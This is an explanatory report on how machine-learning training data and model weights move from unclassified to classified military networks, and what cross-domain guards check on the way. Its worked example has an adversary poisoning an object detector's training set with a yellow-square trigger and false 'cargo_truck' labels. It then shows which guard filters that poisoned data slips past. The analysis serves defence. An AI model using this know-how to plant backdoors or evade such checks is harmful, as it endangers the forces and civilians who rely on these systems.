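# Moving Machine-Learning Training Data Between Unclassified and Classified Military Networks

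## What are security domains, guards and training data?

Armed forces run separate computer networks for different levels of secrecy, and the data used to train their machine-learning models often has to move between them. For example, photographs for a vehicle-recognition model may start on an unclassified network, where commercial suppliers and contractors work. The model may be needed on a classified network because it will run inside a weapon or because the military wants to train it further on secret data. Somebody then has to move the photographs up through the equipment that guards the boundary.

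Two kinds of protection matter at that boundary. Confidentiality is protection against disclosure, and integrity is protection against improper change. A photograph bought on the open market contains no secrets, so moving it onto a Secret network discloses nothing. Integrity is the greater concern, because a model trained on photographs that someone has tampered with may not work as intended.

### Domains, sides and Impact Levels

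A security domain is a network or system that runs at one security level, under one security policy and one authority. The definition from NIST, the US standards institute, omits the level. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a briefing from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, lists three American networks among its examples. NIPRNet carries the military's unclassified traffic and reaches the internet through controlled access points. SIPRNet carries information up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret intelligence.

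The security level covers the information's classification, which foreign partners may see it, and any special compartments it belongs to. SIPRNet and a Secret network that the United States shares with allies are therefore two domains, even though both are Secret. A domain can also be very small. Adam's examples include the CAN bus, the internal wiring over which a vehicle's components exchange messages.

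The low side is the less classified of two domains, and the high side is the more classified. The terms are relative, so SIPRNet is the high side when it receives data from NIPRNet and the low side when it sends data to JWICS.

The Pentagon uses another scale, the Impact Level, for cloud services. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the military's network infrastructure, assigns levels by the sensitivity of the information and the harm that would follow if it leaked, was altered or became unavailable. The table follows DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (January 2025), the security requirements guide for cloud companies.

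| Impact Level | What it holds | Usual connection | Required confidentiality and integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and unclassified information without special controls | Internet | Moderate |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI), which law or policy requires agencies to safeguard | NIPRNet for most military users | Moderate |
| 5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet for most military users | High |
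| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | SIPRNet or an approved private circuit | High |

DISA merged the former Levels 1 and 3 into Levels 2 and 4 without renumbering the rest, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* reported. The boundary between Levels 4 and 5 has moved more recently. Armis' *Understanding DISA’s 2025 IL4/IL5 Changes* (2026), a vendor's paper, describes a July 2025 revision of how DISA determines the levels. Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), another vendor's page, dates a newer edition of DISA's guide to December 2025. The table is therefore most reliable as an outline of the general scheme.

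In current systems, the line between unclassified and classified work falls between Impact Levels 5 and 6. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, offers ChatGPT at Level 5 for sensitive but unclassified work, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). The eight companies that agreed in May 2026 to supply AI for classified networks will work at Levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Level 7 "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Level 7 has no row in the table, and DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), the companion volume for military customers, leaves missions above Secret to other policies.

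Unclassified data may sit on a classified system. DISA lets the owner of a military system process information at a higher level than it needs, and Level 6 accepts unclassified material alongside Secret. A program office therefore breaks no rule by copying unclassified photographs from Level 4 to Level 6. The move raises the photographs' integrity protection from "moderate" to "high", but it does nothing about changes that somebody made to them before the move.

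### Air gaps, diodes and cross-domain solutions

An air gap separates two systems if they have no physical connection and data moves between them only by hand, under human control. This is the official American definition, reprinted in *Glossary Cybersecurity Terms* (2020) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. An administrator can carry a disk from an unclassified machine to a Secret one without breaking the air gap. A Secret network that receives files automatically from an unclassified one has no air gap under this definition, however tightly the military controls the link.

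A data diode is hardware that lets data travel in one direction only. A common design puts a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other, so no signal can return. A diode pointing from the low side to the high side lets files move up and prevents leaks back through that link. Because the sender gets no acknowledgement, it has to add redundancy or send a file more than once in case part of it is lost. A diode does not check whether the content is sound.

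A cross-domain solution (CDS) is an approved system that controls access or data transfer between security domains. NIST's *cross domain solution* glossary entry covers both manual and automatic operation, and a CDS may consist of several devices. *Birds of a Feather* (Bachicha, 2022), a talk by the engineer who led this work at Sandia National Laboratories, names diodes and "sneakernet" (carrying media by hand) as methods of cross-domain transfer. According to Adam, one reason to install a CDS is to reduce the malware and accidental disclosures that come with carrying removable media.

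Adam divides these systems into access, transfer and multilevel types.

An access CDS lets a person at one computer work in another domain without moving files between the two. Keyboard and mouse signals go down to the low side, and video comes back up. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which maintains the government's security glossary, stresses that a single device gives its user access to several domains. An analyst at a SIPRNet desk could look through a contractor's photographs this way, but could not save them to the Secret network for training. Adam counts more access systems in use than any other type.

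A transfer CDS moves the data itself, in one direction or both, and filters it on the way to remove malicious content and reduce accidental disclosure. Moving a training dataset requires this type.

A multilevel CDS stores information of several classifications together, usually in a database or file store, and shows each user only what they are allowed to see. Every item carries a security marking, and changing the marking generally requires a transfer CDS attached to the store. Downgrading means lowering the classification of information so that it can go to a lower domain.

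A guard is a transfer CDS that inspects, filters and releases data passing between domains. A firewall, by contrast, usually stands between networks at the same level. It examines packets, the small units into which networks cut their traffic, and forwards those its rules allow, so machines on either side can hold a live connection. Adam compares a firewall to closing doors that are normally open, and a CDS to opening doors that are normally closed. A guard receives the whole file or message, checks the contents against rules for that type of data, and passes on what the rules allow, without forwarding any packets. Only a few services, such as e-mail and file transfer, can cross.

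Guards also undergo much heavier testing than firewalls. Commercial testing is enough for a firewall, but a CDS must pass through a government-run programme. The National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), writes the security requirements and oversees the tests. Adam estimates that building a new CDS costs millions of dollars and takes two to five years or more, and advises programmes to buy an existing product and adjust its rules where they can.

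### How an object detector learns

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name such as "truck" and a confidence score. The program receives the image as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 in total. The detector combines these with millions of adjustable numbers, called model weights, through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. The weights determine which boxes come out, and before training they are random or copied from a model trained on other pictures, so the boxes are of little use for the new task.

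Training uses examples to adjust the weights. Each example is an image with its labels. A label is the answer attached to an example, in this case a box around a vehicle and the name of its class. A person usually draws the box and picks the name, sometimes by correcting software's first attempt. All the examples together are called the training set.

The training software repeats one short cycle. It runs a small batch of images through the detector, compares the output with the labels, and computes a single number for how wrong the output was, the loss. Part of the loss concerns the class. If the detector gave probability $p$ to the class on the label, a standard choice for this part is $-\ln p$. A detector that gave "tank" a probability of 0.2 on an image labelled "tank" incurs a loss of about 1.61, and at 0.9 the loss falls to about 0.11. Another part measures how badly the predicted box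 overlaps the labelled one. The software then calculates, for every weight $w$, how the total loss $L$ would respond to a slight change in that weight, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The constant $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of each step. With 100,000 images in batches of 16, one pass through the training set takes 6,250 steps, and training typically takes dozens of passes.

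Training strengthens whatever patterns in the pixels bring the output closer to the labels, without anyone writing down what a tank looks like. Those patterns may include long barrels and tracks, but also snow if most of the tanks in the collection happen to stand in it. The labels are the software's only source of truth, so a label that names the wrong class pushes the weights towards the wrong answer.

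Engineers test whether the detector has learned something general by running it on a validation set, which consists of labelled images not used to adjust the weights. If the set contains 1,000 labelled trucks and the detector finds 920, its recall for trucks is 92%. If it reported 1,000 trucks and 920 of those reports were correct, its precision is also 92%. A detector that has only memorised its training images scores badly on this test. However, the score does not reflect faults that appear only under conditions missing from the validation set.

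Training produces a file of weights. A detector with 25 million weights at four bytes each takes up about 100 megabytes, far less than the photographs used to train it. The machine that runs the detector needs the weights and the program, but not the photographs.

Data poisoning is altering training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns in training but does not show in ordinary use. A trigger is the input feature that activates the backdoor, such as a particular painted pattern on a vehicle's roof.

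### The vehicle detector

Public documents describe guards, classified networks and the labelling of military data separately. No known public document follows one dataset through to a weapon, so this section uses an invented example.

In the example, a military program office wants a drone camera to detect vehicles on the ground. It buys 100,000 commercial overhead images and chooses five classes: car, bus, cargo truck, armoured carrier and tank. A contractor's staff draw a box around each vehicle and label it with its class on an unclassified network. The program office decides whether the material counts as CUI. If it does, the work needs Impact Level 4 or higher, because DISA forbids outside cloud developers from creating or storing CUI at Level 2.

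The office then sends the images and labels through a guard to a Secret network, where its engineers train the detector on all 100,000 images. They check it against a separate validation set from the same supplier, labelled by the same contractor. Once they are satisfied with the scores, they install the weights on the drone. This step may cross another boundary, because an aircraft can contain its own security domains. Adam lists aircraft among the places where the military installs small tactical CDS.

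Suppose an adversary altered 100 of the images, or one in a thousand, while they were still on the contractor's network. In each pass through the training set, the altered images appear in at most 100 of the 6,250 steps, but over 50 passes the training software uses each one 50 times. The adversary does not need access to the Secret network, because the program office carries the altered images there along with the 99,900 unaltered ones.

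## How does unclassified training data reach classified military systems?

In the vehicle-detector example, a supplier collected the images, a contractor labelled them on the low side, and the program office sent both up. An office can instead send up unlabelled images for cleared staff to label on the high side, or train the model on the low side and send up only the weights. If the images start out classified, it can downgrade copies, have people label those on the low side, and bring the labels back up.

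These four routes differ in what crosses the boundary, and so in who gets a chance to alter it first.

| Route | What moves up | Who could alter it on the low side |
|---|---|---|
| Collect low, label high | Images without labels | The image supplier, and anyone with access to the networks that store the images |
| Collect low, label low | Images and labels | The same people, plus the labelling company and its workers |
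| Train low, move the weights | A file of weights | The same people, plus the model's developers and anyone whose material entered the training data |
| Downgrade, label low, return | Labels, sometimes with the images | The labelling company, its workers, and anyone with access to their networks |

The last column is an inference from who handles the material at each stage. None of the cases below involves proven tampering.

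### Why programmes work on the low side

Labelling 100,000 images takes about 3,300 hours if drawing and checking the boxes takes two minutes per image. That is a month's work for 21 people. The office has to do more labelling whenever it adds a class or changes the definition of one. On a Secret network, every labeller needs a clearance.

Commercial labelling companies can recruit almost anybody, so they can find language skills that few militaries could assemble in a cleared team at short notice. Appen, an Australian supplier of AI training data, claims a workforce of a million people who speak more than 500 languages, according to *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), a Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. When Appen needed Somali speakers to transcribe recordings, it looked for them in Kenya because sanctions made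 it too difficult to pay people in Somalia.

The tools are also better outside classified networks. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one US official says a commercial chatbot at home lets them finish in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate about general office work, but labelling software faces a similar obstacle because someone has to approve a program before it can run on a classified network.

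Commercial imagery arrives unclassified, so the office does not have to move it to a classified network until labelling is finished. Copying a file up is usually much easier than bringing it back, because a file on a Secret network generally needs a review before anyone may release it to an unclassified one, even if its contents were already public. If the office moves the images before they are labelled, it can no longer easily use uncleared labellers.

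### Project Maven's crowd workers

Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to help analysts find objects in drone video, is a well-documented case of low-side labelling. Emails obtained by The Intercept show that in October 2017 Google sent raw images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, a company that split large jobs into small online tasks. The images were wide-area motion imagery, which covers a large area repeatedly so that analysts can follow movement on the ground.

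CrowdFlower's workers identified the parts of each image so that Google's software could learn to tell buildings, trees and other objects apart. Over the following month, Google's engineers improved the guidelines and the project began to show results.

The workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. Will Pleskow, an account executive at the company, by then renamed Figure Eight, confirmed this to The Intercept in September 2018. He said customers could choose to identify themselves but mostly stayed anonymous. A former worker said instructions usually gave some reason for the task, such as helping machines recognise a product, without naming the company that would receive the data.

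A worker on such a platform can mislabel the images in their own queue but cannot alter the images themselves. Staff at the platform or at Google could alter both the labels and the images. Keeping the project anonymous gives some protection, because a saboteur would first have to recognise it, but the protection is weak when the images are overhead views and the instructions ask for buildings and vehicles. Figure Eight had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia, Russia and the United States, though The Intercept did not establish which of them worked on Maven.

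The emails cover only the data's path on the unclassified side, not how the labels, or a model trained on them, reached the analysts' systems. Google later announced that it would not renew its Maven work after the first phase. When The Intercept asked whether crowd workers were still contributing, Google referred the question to Figure Eight, which did not respond.

Appen's contracts suggest that the practice extends beyond images. Between 2005 and 2020, military agencies awarded the company $17 million in contracts for language projects. One was for a database of Somali telephone conversations, with transcripts, for building speech-recognition systems. Another, worth $145,000, mentioned the Rivet Joint, an American aircraft that intercepts communications and radar signals.

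Ismail, a Somali refugee, transcribed recordings for Appen from a camp in Kenya at various times between 2015 and 2018. The platform hid even the project manager's name from him. The reporters could not connect his tasks to any military contract, and they do not know whether the Air Force used Appen's data to process what the aircraft collects, to test something new or to train its crews. One military unit answered their freedom of information requests with 720 fully redacted pages.

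Even a labelling company that turns down military work may not know where its labels end up. *'I hope this isn't for weapons'* (Miceli, 2024) describes a Syrian refugee in Bulgaria who labelled satellite images and feared they showed her own country. Her manager said the company refused warfare projects and the client made autopilots for air transport. The client's website also advertised the technology for drones, including surveillance drones. Miceli found no proof of military use.

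Outsiders who break into a contractor's network could also alter the data. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) found security weaknesses at all four military organisations and both contractors it examined. One contractor did not scan its network for viruses. One kept no reports of system activity, which would make it hard to find out who had changed a label. Two of the military organisations did not review their networks for unusual activity.

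The auditors were mainly worried about theft. An intruder who can copy a dataset may also be able to change it, but the audit did not test for that. It covered only six organisations, and most of the military offices involved agreed to fix the problems, so its findings are weak evidence about contractors in 2026.

### Downgrading images for labelling

The Intercept describes the Maven pictures as satellite images, although militaries mostly collect wide-area motion imagery from aircraft. If a military aircraft took them, officials must have decided that uncleared people could see them. Either the military had never classified the images, or an official had downgraded them. Maven may therefore be a case of downgrading for labelling, but neither The Intercept's reporting nor the emails confirm this.

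To downgrade an image, an authorized official would first decide which parts are secret. Staff would then make a copy that leaves those parts out, perhaps by cropping it, lowering its resolution, or deleting the time, place and sensor details stored in the file. A reviewer or a guard would release the copy to the low side, where labellers would draw their boxes, and the labels would go back up through the guard. The release could disclose more than the official intended.

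This route has one advantage for integrity, because the original images never leave the high side. The office can import only the label files and attach them to its own originals. If the released copy has half the width and height of the original, a box corner at pixel (100, 60) in the copy belongs at (200, 120) in the original. An adversary who altered the copies' pixels would then have no direct effect on training, although the imported labels could still misidentify vehicles. The office loses this advantage if it trains on the returned copies.

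Downgrading depends on classification decisions, which Pentagon leaders consider slow and unreliable. In October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI tools for classifying and declassifying material, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. He wrote that current procedures produce incorrect classifications and trap "vital data in stovepipes". An earlier Air Force notice mentioned frequent overclassification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. If the pilot succeeds, it could make downgrading data for labelling more practical.

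### Is labelling moving to cleared staff?

An office can keep outsiders away from its labels by sending up the images unlabelled and having cleared staff draw the boxes on the Secret network. In the vehicle-detector example, an adversary on the contractor's network could still alter the pixels of 100 images but could no longer change their labels. The cleared staff remain a risk. In the 2020 audit, a Marine Corps analyst saw no threat to his office's AI systems because they had no internet connection and he trusted his colleagues. The auditors replied that authorised staff could still commit sabotage or theft.

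The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the military and the intelligence agencies, has made the largest public investment in labelling. NGA (2024) invited bids for Sequoia, a contract worth up to $708 million over a maximum of seven years, and called it the agency's largest data-labelling effort to date. NGA said the contract would support programmes including Maven's computer-vision work. The agency took over Maven from the Defense Department in 2022, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*.

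NGA awarded Sequoia in September 2025 to Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia startup that specialises in labelling for classified systems. Its partners include the US arm of BAE Systems and Vantor, the satellite-imagery company formerly called Maxar Intelligence. The contract runs for three years, with an option for four more, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*.

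Within eight years, the same programme went from anonymous crowd workers to a contractor with experience of classified work, which suggests that NGA wants tighter control over who labels its imagery. The change does not prove that all the labelling now happens on classified networks, because Enabled Intelligence offers labelling for "sensitive and classified" data, and sensitive data may be unclassified. NGA put the full request for proposals on a classified website, so the public cannot read it. The $708 million is a ceiling, and actual orders may come to much less.

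Sequoia also covers only part of the military. It supports geospatial intelligence work across several agencies, but an Army office that wants to recognise trucks, or an Air Force unit that needs transcripts, can hire someone else. Labelling of intelligence imagery is probably moving towards cleared staff, but the direction elsewhere is unclear. Using cleared labellers also does not address the data a model was trained on before they started work, which matters when a programme begins with someone else's model.

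### Moving a trained model up

Engineers rarely need to start an object detector from random weights. They can take a model that others have trained on public images and continue training it on their own images, which is called fine-tuning. If the first stage of training happens on an unclassified network, engineers only have to move the model's weights to the classified one.

The file of weights that reaches a guard contains millions of numbers and none of the examples that produced them. If 100 of the training images were bad, the guard receives weights affected by those images but cannot check the images themselves. Anyone who supplied or labelled the original data, developed the model, or could replace the file before the transfer could have corrupted the weights. The military may also be unable to examine the data later, because commercial developers seldom hand over their full training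 sets.

Large commercial models are the clearest public example. Their developers train them on enormous collections of text and images, much of it from the public internet. The May 2026 agreements will put such models on classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a release from the War Department (formerly the Department of Defense), lists the eight companies as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

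The announcement did not mean that all eight companies' models were already running there. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies had contracts while others were still settling the details. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it was also unclear how the military would use the tools.

Firmer evidence comes from September 2026, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, told reporters that the military had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to those of other companies. The Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over the limits the company wanted on military use. Michael said the work on Maven had moved months earlier, and its users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT as well as xAI's Grok. Vincent also reports that deployment methods differ between classified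 and unclassified workspaces. Each new model or version needs new weights on the classified network, so weights are probably crossing fairly regularly, although Michael did not describe any transfers.

The company itself may handle much of the work. Oracle told Edwards (2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*) that it runs cloud regions for the US government at Level 6 and for Top Secret programmes. A company with such a region can install a model on machines it already operates inside the classified environment. The rules for bringing in commercial services are still under review. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reported that in late October 2026 Michael ordered a study of how vendors obtain security authorisation, network access and accounts on classified networks.

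An unusually detailed account of a physical delivery involves Los Alamos, one of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived there with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, one of OpenAI's models. The laboratory wanted to install the model on its supercomputer, Venado. The account is from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), as quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

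Venado served general scientific research at first. Vox reports that the laboratory moved it to a secure network in August so that weapons scientists could use it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed late that month that Venado was running o3 after moving to a classified network "earlier this year". By Vox's chronology, the weights were already on Venado and crossed the boundary when the laboratory moved the whole machine to the secure network. The armed escort and locks protected the weights from theft and tampering on the road, but could not protect against anything that went wrong while OpenAI was training the model.

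### Enterprise services and removable media

A dataset usually crosses in one of two ways. The first is an enterprise CDS, a guard that one organisation runs as a shared service for many users. DISA runs one for the military. Adam estimates that a new guard takes years and millions of dollars, so few program offices would want their own.

To use the service, an office typically needs approval for a particular data flow. It names the sending and receiving systems, the file types and the expected volume, and the operators set up rules to match. Staff then place the files on a low-side server, and files that pass the guard's checks arrive on a high-side server. Once the flow is running, the office can send new images every week without repeating the whole approval process.

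The second way is to carry the data by hand on removable media. The authorised carrier, whom the military often calls a data transfer agent, obtains approval, scans the files for malware, copies them to a disc, carries it across, scans it again on the classified side and records the transfer. A write-once disc cannot carry anything back from the classified side. A rewritable drive is riskier, and it generally has to be treated as Secret once it has been plugged into a Secret machine.

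Size affects the choice. If the program office cuts its 100,000 images to 640 by 640 pixels, they take up about 123 gigabytes before compression. They would need five standard Blu-ray discs, which is manageable once but tiresome if the supplier sends new images every week. The detector's 100 megabytes of weights would easily fit on one CD.

The people who run the transfer, either the service's administrators or the transfer agent, could also alter the data. An office can catch such changes by computing a cryptographic hash of each file before and after the move. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if even one bit of the file does. Matching hashes show that the file arrived as it left, but the check does not detect changes made on the low side before the office computed the first hash.

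### How often does this happen?

It seems fair to say that commercial models often reach classified military systems. The Pentagon has named its suppliers, and a senior official has described one set of models replacing another on classified systems within months.

The evidence on datasets comes from a handful of cases. Uncleared workers labelled imagery for Maven, and the military bought language data from a company that relied on gig workers. There is no public account of the data in either case moving to classified networks, and no public count of similar projects. In 2020, auditors found that the Pentagon lacked a standard definition of AI and a process to account accurately for its AI projects. Its AI centre was then planning a shared store of data, tools and models at several classification levels, which suggests that officials expected many programmes to need the same material on different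 networks.

Dataset transfers are probably frequent, because uncleared labour is cheap and commercial imagery is readily available. This is a judgement based on incentives, and nobody has published a figure to test it against.

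## What does a guard check when a dataset passes through it?

The vehicle-detector dataset that the program office sends through a guard contains 200,000 files. Half are photographs, and half are annotation files, each listing the boxes and class names for one photograph. The guard runs every file through a series of filters and releases it to the Secret network only if it passes them all.

Guard operators do not publish their settings, so this sequence comes from public requirements and guidance. The main American document is SP 800-53 Revision 5, NIST's catalogue of security controls for government systems. Its control AC-4, "information flow enforcement", covers what may travel between systems. Most of AC-4's numbered enhancements concern cross-domain equipment, and they leave each organisation to specify details such as the permitted file types and when a person must look at the data.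 Two guards could therefore both comply with AC-4 and run quite different checks.

### The photograph and its annotation

Suppose that the file 041733.jpg shows a tank from above. An adversary on the contractor's network has edited a yellow square, four pixels wide, onto the tank's roof. The adversary has also changed the class in the annotation file from "tank" to "cargo_truck". If enough such pairs reach the training set, the detector may learn to report any tank with a yellow square as a truck. The annotation file, in a format invented for this example, reads:

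```xml
<annotation>
  <marking>UNCLASSIFIED</marking>
  <image>041733.jpg</image>
  <object>
    <class>cargo_truck</class>
    <xmin>212</xmin>
    <ymin>305</ymin>
    <xmax>238</xmax>
    <ymax>317</ymax>
  </object>
</annotation>
```

The table takes the two files through the guard. Real guards may combine steps or run them in another order.

| Step | AC-4 enhancement | What it would stop | What it leaves untouched |
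|---|---|---|---|
| Sender authentication | 17 | Files from an unapproved server or account | Changes made before the approved server sent the files |
| Protocol termination | 7, where the link is one-way | Live connections and malformed network traffic | Everything inside the files |
| File-type identification | 12 | A program renamed "041733.jpg" | Any genuine JPEG |
| Decomposition | 4, 5, 13 | Encrypted archives and files nested too deeply to inspect | The pixels and the annotation's fields |
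| Schema validation | 8, 14 | A class called "tnak", or a box outside the image | "cargo_truck" on a tank |
| Malware scanning | 15 | Known malicious code | Files that contain no code |
| Re-encoding | 24 | Code or data hidden in the JPEG's structure | What the picture shows |
| Metadata removal | 25 | Location, camera details and comments | The pixels |
| Keyword and marking checks | 1, 8 | A file marked Top Secret | The class name and the pixels |
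| Human review | 9 | A picture or label that a reviewer sees is wrong | Whatever the reviewer does not open or notice |
| Release | 8 | Files that failed a filter | Files that passed |

### Connection and sender

A guard ends the sender's network connection at its own low-side interface, extracts the file from the incoming traffic, and starts a new transmission on the other side. Engineers call this a protocol break. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) describes how a guard can receive data over TCP, in which the receiver acknowledges what arrives, and send it on over UDP, which needs no reply and therefore works through a diode. Attempts to probe the Secret network end at the guard, while the file goes on to the next filter.

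The guard also checks where the file came from. Enhancement 17 calls for it to identify and authenticate the source and destination of the transfer, whether each is an organisation, a system, an application, a service or a person. A digital signature can show that the contractor's key signed the annotation file and that nobody has changed the file since. In the example, the adversary changed the class before the contractor signed the file, so the signature is valid.

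The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends limiting the size, number and types of files, and blocking traffic or raising an alert when it exceeds those limits or arrives at an unusual time. The program office would have to agree on the volume of its transfer in advance, because 200,000 files arriving in one night might otherwise set off an alarm. These limits would not reveal that the adversary had altered 100 photographs, because the changes barely affect the total.

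### Identifying the files and taking them apart

Enhancement 12 requires a guard to check more than a file's name when identifying its type. A JPEG starts with the bytes FF D8 FF, so the guard can detect a program that has only been renamed as one. The guard then checks that the rest of the file follows the JPEG specification and that its values are consistent with each other. For example, if the header gives a width of 640 pixels, the compressed data must decode to 640 columns.

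NIST requires this validation to be both syntactic and semantic. The semantic part concerns the meaning of the file's own fields, not what the picture shows. No format specification covers whether the vehicle in a JPEG matches the class name in a separate annotation file.

Decomposition splits a file into parts so that the right filter can inspect each one. A JPEG contains tables for decompressing the image, the compressed pixels, and optional segments for comments and camera details. It may also contain a thumbnail, which is usually another small JPEG and needs its own inspection. The annotation file splits more easily, into a marking, an image name, a class and four numbers.

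Archives complicate this step. A contractor might pack 200,000 small files into a few large archives, but enhancement 5 limits how deeply files may be nested inside other files, based on what the inspection tools can unpack. If the contractor adds a password, enhancement 4 requires the guard to decrypt the archive, block it or handle it under another approved procedure.

### Checking the annotation against a schema

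A schema is a list of the fields a file may contain and the values each field may take. *Content Filtering*, from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, describes checking XML documents against a strictly defined schema. It requires agencies to validate all data passing through a content filter at Confidential and above, and to block whatever fails. Enhancement 14 similarly calls for fully enumerated formats, which list every permitted structure and kind of content.

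For the vehicle detector, the schema could require:

- the marking "UNCLASSIFIED"
- an image name of six digits followed by ".jpg"
- one of five class names: car, bus, cargo_truck, armoured_carrier or tank
- four whole numbers from 0 to 640, with each minimum smaller than its maximum

This filter would reject a misspelled class, a sixth class, a box that extends beyond the image, and an extra field containing a script. The older version of the XML Schema language cannot compare two fields, so the operators might need a separate rule to check that the minimum is smaller than the maximum.

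The altered annotation passes because "cargo_truck" is on the list. The guard could reject it only by identifying what the photograph shows. A box has 641 × 640 ÷ 2 = 205,120 possible pairs of horizontal limits and as many pairs of vertical limits. With five classes, the schema accepts $205{,}120^2 \times 5$, or about 210 billion, different entries for a single vehicle. If a careful supervisor would tolerate an error of three pixels on each side of the box, only $7^4 = 2{,}401$ of those entries are right for this tank.

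The office could ask for tighter rules. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, the box in the example is 7.8 metres long and 3.6 metres wide. A rule limiting cars to six metres in length would reject this tank if the adversary had labelled it "car". A length limit would not catch the label "cargo_truck", because army trucks are often as long as tanks. A width rule might do better, but boxes around vehicles parked at an angle are wider than the vehicles. Each rule also needs testing and will block some correct labels.

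### Malware scanning and re-encoding

Attackers exploit mistakes in how software interprets an image file's structure. For example, a segment that declares a false length may make a faulty decoder write outside its own memory and run code from the file. A malware scanner looks for patterns from earlier attacks and may open a file in an isolated environment to see what it does, but it can miss a new attack.

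The Australian Signals Directorate considers transformation more effective than detection where possible. The guard converts the file into another format that keeps the information people need but changes the underlying bytes. Enhancement 24 similarly calls for the guard to parse incoming data into a normalised internal format and build a new file from it.

For the photograph, the guard could decode the JPEG into a grid of 640 × 640 × 3 colour values, discard the original and compress the grid into a new JPEG. This conversion removes the comments, the thumbnail and any bytes after the end of the image, because the grid holds only colour values. GCSB (2025) notes that XML files, such as the annotation, do not benefit from conversion, so their protection depends on the schema. It also considers conversion more secure than sanitisation, which removes the dangerous parts of a file and leaves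 the rest unchanged.

An attacker might use the hostile file to take control of the decoder that converts it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed this with an import pattern that separates transforming a file from verifying the result. David Tutin, writing for Glasswall, a company that sells such filters, describes a version in which software transforms the data and programmable hardware verifies it before transfer.

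This works because a simple format is easy to verify. An uncompressed bitmap of 640 by 640 pixels can consist of a 54-byte header and exactly 1,228,800 bytes of colour values, so the verifier only needs to check the header and the length. Even if an attacker controls the decoder, the verifier blocks any output that does not fit the format. However, every sequence of 1,228,800 bytes is a valid set of colours, so the verifier does not block the yellow square.

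The square is also information that a good transformation should keep. Recompressing the picture may disturb a faint pattern, but a bright square would probably remain visible.

Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the NCSC is deprecating its original import and export patterns and will introduce new ones over time. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) describes cross-domain security as managing risk along the whole data flow, and rejects the idea that a single appliance can eliminate it. Instead, a pipeline of functions builds confidence in data as it moves between areas with different levels of trust. This would allow label checks before the data reaches the guard, though neither source mentions training data.

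### What cleaning does to a dataset

Re-encoding a JPEG changes its bytes, so its hash will not match the one computed on the low side, even if the guard worked perfectly. An office can still use a hash comparison to check files that cross on disc or pass through the guard unchanged. For re-encoded files, the operators need another record linking each output to its input. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that a guard check the data's history inside the system before release, for example through a signature from the software that coordinates the filters.

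Removing metadata can also make correct labels wrong. Some cameras store a photograph sideways and record in its metadata how software should rotate it. If the labelling tool applied that rotation and the guard deletes the metadata without rotating the pixels, every box in the annotation will be in the wrong place. The same guidance advises operators to tell users when the guard will modify their data and what effect that may have. A program office could test for such errors by sending a few dozen image-annotation pairs through the guard and drawing the boxes on the released images.

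The deleted metadata might have included the name of the editing program that the adversary used. An adversary can forge or erase such details, but deleting the metadata still leaves investigators on the high side with less evidence, so the office may want to keep the original files on the low side.

### Keywords, markings and human reviewers

The marking check compares the classification on a file with the level of its destination. Under enhancement 1, an item marked Secret may go to a Secret destination, but an item marked Top Secret may not. The annotation is marked "UNCLASSIFIED" and passes. A keyword filter searches for words on a prohibited list. On an upward transfer, a hit may mean somebody has already put classified material on the low side by mistake.

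Keyword filters work on text. NIST classes photographs, video and audio as unstructured data, whose form makes it hard to write rules for judging how sensitive the content is. Where a fully automated decision is not possible, Enhancement 9 allows a human review instead of the filters or in addition to them. The organisation decides which transfers need a review.

Human review is the only step that might catch a tank labelled as a truck, although software could be added to compare images with their labels. The reviewer would need to see the photograph with the box and class drawn on it, because the JPEG and the annotation each look normal on their own. The reviewer would also need to recognise military vehicles from above, which is a different skill from spotting secrets in a document.

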